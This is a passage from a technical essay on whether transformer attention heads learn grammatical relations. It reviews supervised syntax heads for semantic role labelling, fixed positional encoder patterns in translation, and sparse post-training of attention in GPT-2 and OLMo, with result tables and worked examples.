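Designers can also supply the relation themselves. Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, built a system for working out who did what to whom in a sentence. They trained one head to attend from each word to its governor by adding this term to the loss:

$$-\lambda \sum_t \log \alpha_{t,\,g(t)}$$

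Here $g(t)$ is the governor of word $t$ in a treebank, so the term is smallest when the head gives the governor all its attention. During training, later layers received the correct governors instead of the head's own choices, so they could learn to rely on accurate grammatical information. After training, the system could use either its own head's choices or links from a separate parser.

On Wall Street Journal text, the trained head found 94.9% of governors. The best single head that Clark and colleagues tested in BERT found 34.5%. Attention can therefore represent nearly a whole dependency parse in one head, and the low scores of ordinary heads are not due to a basic limit of the mechanism. (The comparison favours the trained head somewhat, since it used a more flexible scoring function and the layers below it also learned to support parsing.)

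The system's accuracy at labelling roles shows how useful the relation was. The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of predicted roles that are correct with the share of true roles found. ELMo is a pretrained recurrent model whose word vectors, unlike GloVe's, depend on context.

| What the system uses | GloVe, news | GloVe, other text | ELMo, news | ELMo, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
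| No syntax head | 83.7 | 71.5 | 86.1 | 76.4 |
| Its own syntax head | 83.6 | 71.9 | 86.6 | 78.1 |
| Links from a separate parser | 85.0 | 74.7 | 86.9 | 78.3 |

With GloVe vectors, the system gained almost nothing from its own syntax head. It did better when a more accurate parser supplied the links, and better still with links from the treebank, which raised the score on a development set from 82.4 without syntax to 86.8. So the relation was useful for this task, but an accurate syntax head added almost nothing to what the other heads could learn without supervision.

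The system followed the head's links and made more mistakes when they were wrong, which is an example of the fourth claim from the first section. When its own parse of a sentence was correct and the separate parser's was not, it scored 79.7, compared with 76.0 for the version without syntax. When only the separate parser's parse was correct, the system scored 74.3, slightly below the 75.1 of the version without syntax, and replacing its links with the correct ones raised the score to 77.0.

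It is less clear how much a supplied relation helps once a model has good pretrained vectors. In *Syntax Helps ELMo Understand Semantics*, Strubell and McCallum (2018) used a variant of the system in which the syntax head added 1.6 points on news with GloVe but only 0.3 with ELMo. They suggest that ELMo already provides much of the syntactic information. Strubell and colleagues, however, found that the head helped more with ELMo than with GloVe. In both studies, accurate links from a separate parser still added about one point on news with ELMo.

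Ravishankar and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, trained a multilingual BERT further on parsing while freezing different groups of its parameters. Much of the grammatical structure then appeared in the attention patterns, though how much depended on which parameters they froze. Like the syntax head, this result shows what attention can learn from parsed sentences, but neither shows that a model trained only to predict words would learn the same thing.

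### Replacing learned attention with fixed positions

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) replaced most of the encoder's learned heads with fixed patterns that depend only on position, leaving few heads that could learn grammatical attention. Translation quality remained competitive, and it improved when there was little training data. The fixed patterns may have made the model worse at choosing between the meanings of ambiguous words, for which it may need information from farther away.

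A previous-word head attends to the preceding word whether or not it modifies the current one, but a stack of such heads can still carry information from an adjective to its noun. In "a blue wool hat", one layer can move information about "blue" to "wool", and the next can move it from "wool" to "hat". The feed-forward networks between the layers can help determine which information is kept. In an encoder, heads with fixed attention to later words can also carry information from the noun back to the adjective.

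Good translation without learned encoder heads therefore shows that a translation model doesn't need many encoder heads whose queries and keys match an adjective to the noun it modifies. The model may still use information about which noun that is. Overall translation quality is also a coarse measure of grammar, as the previous section explained, and the decoder still had learned attention.

### Removing most attention links after training

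Newer work tries to make a trained model's attention simpler without telling it which words to link. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every possible attention link. The gate is either open or closed, and the same query and key that produce the attention score also determine its chance of being open:

$$P(\text{gate}_{ij}\ \text{open}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

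A closed gate sets the attention weight to zero after the softmax, and the remaining weights are not rescaled to add up to 1. Further training then reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at or below a chosen limit $\tau$:

$$\min \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{i,j} P(\text{gate}_{ij}\ \text{open}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{prediction}} \leq \tau$$

A multiplier automatically puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below the limit, and more on prediction when the loss rises above it.

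In the hand-made head from the first section, the query of "creature" has a dot product of 4 with each adjective's key, 1 with the article's and 0 with its own. The gates would be open with probabilities of 0.98, 0.98, 0.73 and 0.50, giving about 3.2 expected links. Lowering the last two dot products to −4 would leave about two, both to adjectives. Adding the same number to all of a token's scores doesn't change the attention weights in an ordinary head, but it does change the expected links in a gated one, because the probability of each link depends on how far its dot product is above or below zero.

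| Model | Original loss | Limit on the loss | Links left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the limit. At 0.22%, GPT-2 has fewer than ten links per head on a 64-token text, so most tokens in a given head attend to nothing. OLMo also kept most of its accuracy on a range of standard tests.

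The gates largely remove the need for an attention sink. From about the sixth layer onwards, the sparse GPT-2 gives almost no attention to the first token, while the original gives it a lot. This would make it easier to test the adjective–noun claim on nouns without adjectives.

### Easier to read, or closer to the relation?

The remaining links are easier to explain. Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. To copy a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads, while the sparse version needed 9, which had clear induction patterns. Across all the tasks they tried, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

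They also traced how features at one token affect features at another. In "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of "large" on the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. The keys at "large" responded to features for both "large" and "opposite". So even in the sparse model, interpreting a link to "large" requires knowing what earlier layers have stored there.

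The sparse model is easier to read partly because it works differently from the original GPT-2. After 1.2 million further training steps, the heads that mattered most for two tasks overlapped with the original's by only 40% to 50%. Individual links overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. A modifier head in the sparse model would therefore be weak evidence that the original had one.

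A penalty on links could even move a model away from the grammatical relation. In "a fluffy blue creature", as an earlier section described, "creature" can get both properties from "blue" if an earlier layer has copied "fluffy" there. If the model needs that copy anyway to predict the word after "blue", getting both properties from "blue" adds only one link, while attending from "creature" to both adjectives adds two. The penalty would then favor the first solution, which uses only links to the previous word.

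In some tasks, sparse attention does match the method a person would expect. Draye and colleagues trained small transformers to add two-digit numbers. The ordinary model spread information over nearly all positions. With sparse attention, each digit of the answer attended to the digits it had to add, and the next layer attended to the carry only when there was one. But column addition is a short procedure with few reasonable alternatives, while a model can link adjectives and nouns by position, by meaning or through other words.

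The language tests covered copying, names, years, opposites, categories and code documentation, so they do not show how the sparse models handle adjectives. Comparing the remaining links with parsed sentences would help, if the comparison included a previous-word baseline and enough phrases like "a blue wool hat", where another word separates the adjective from its noun.
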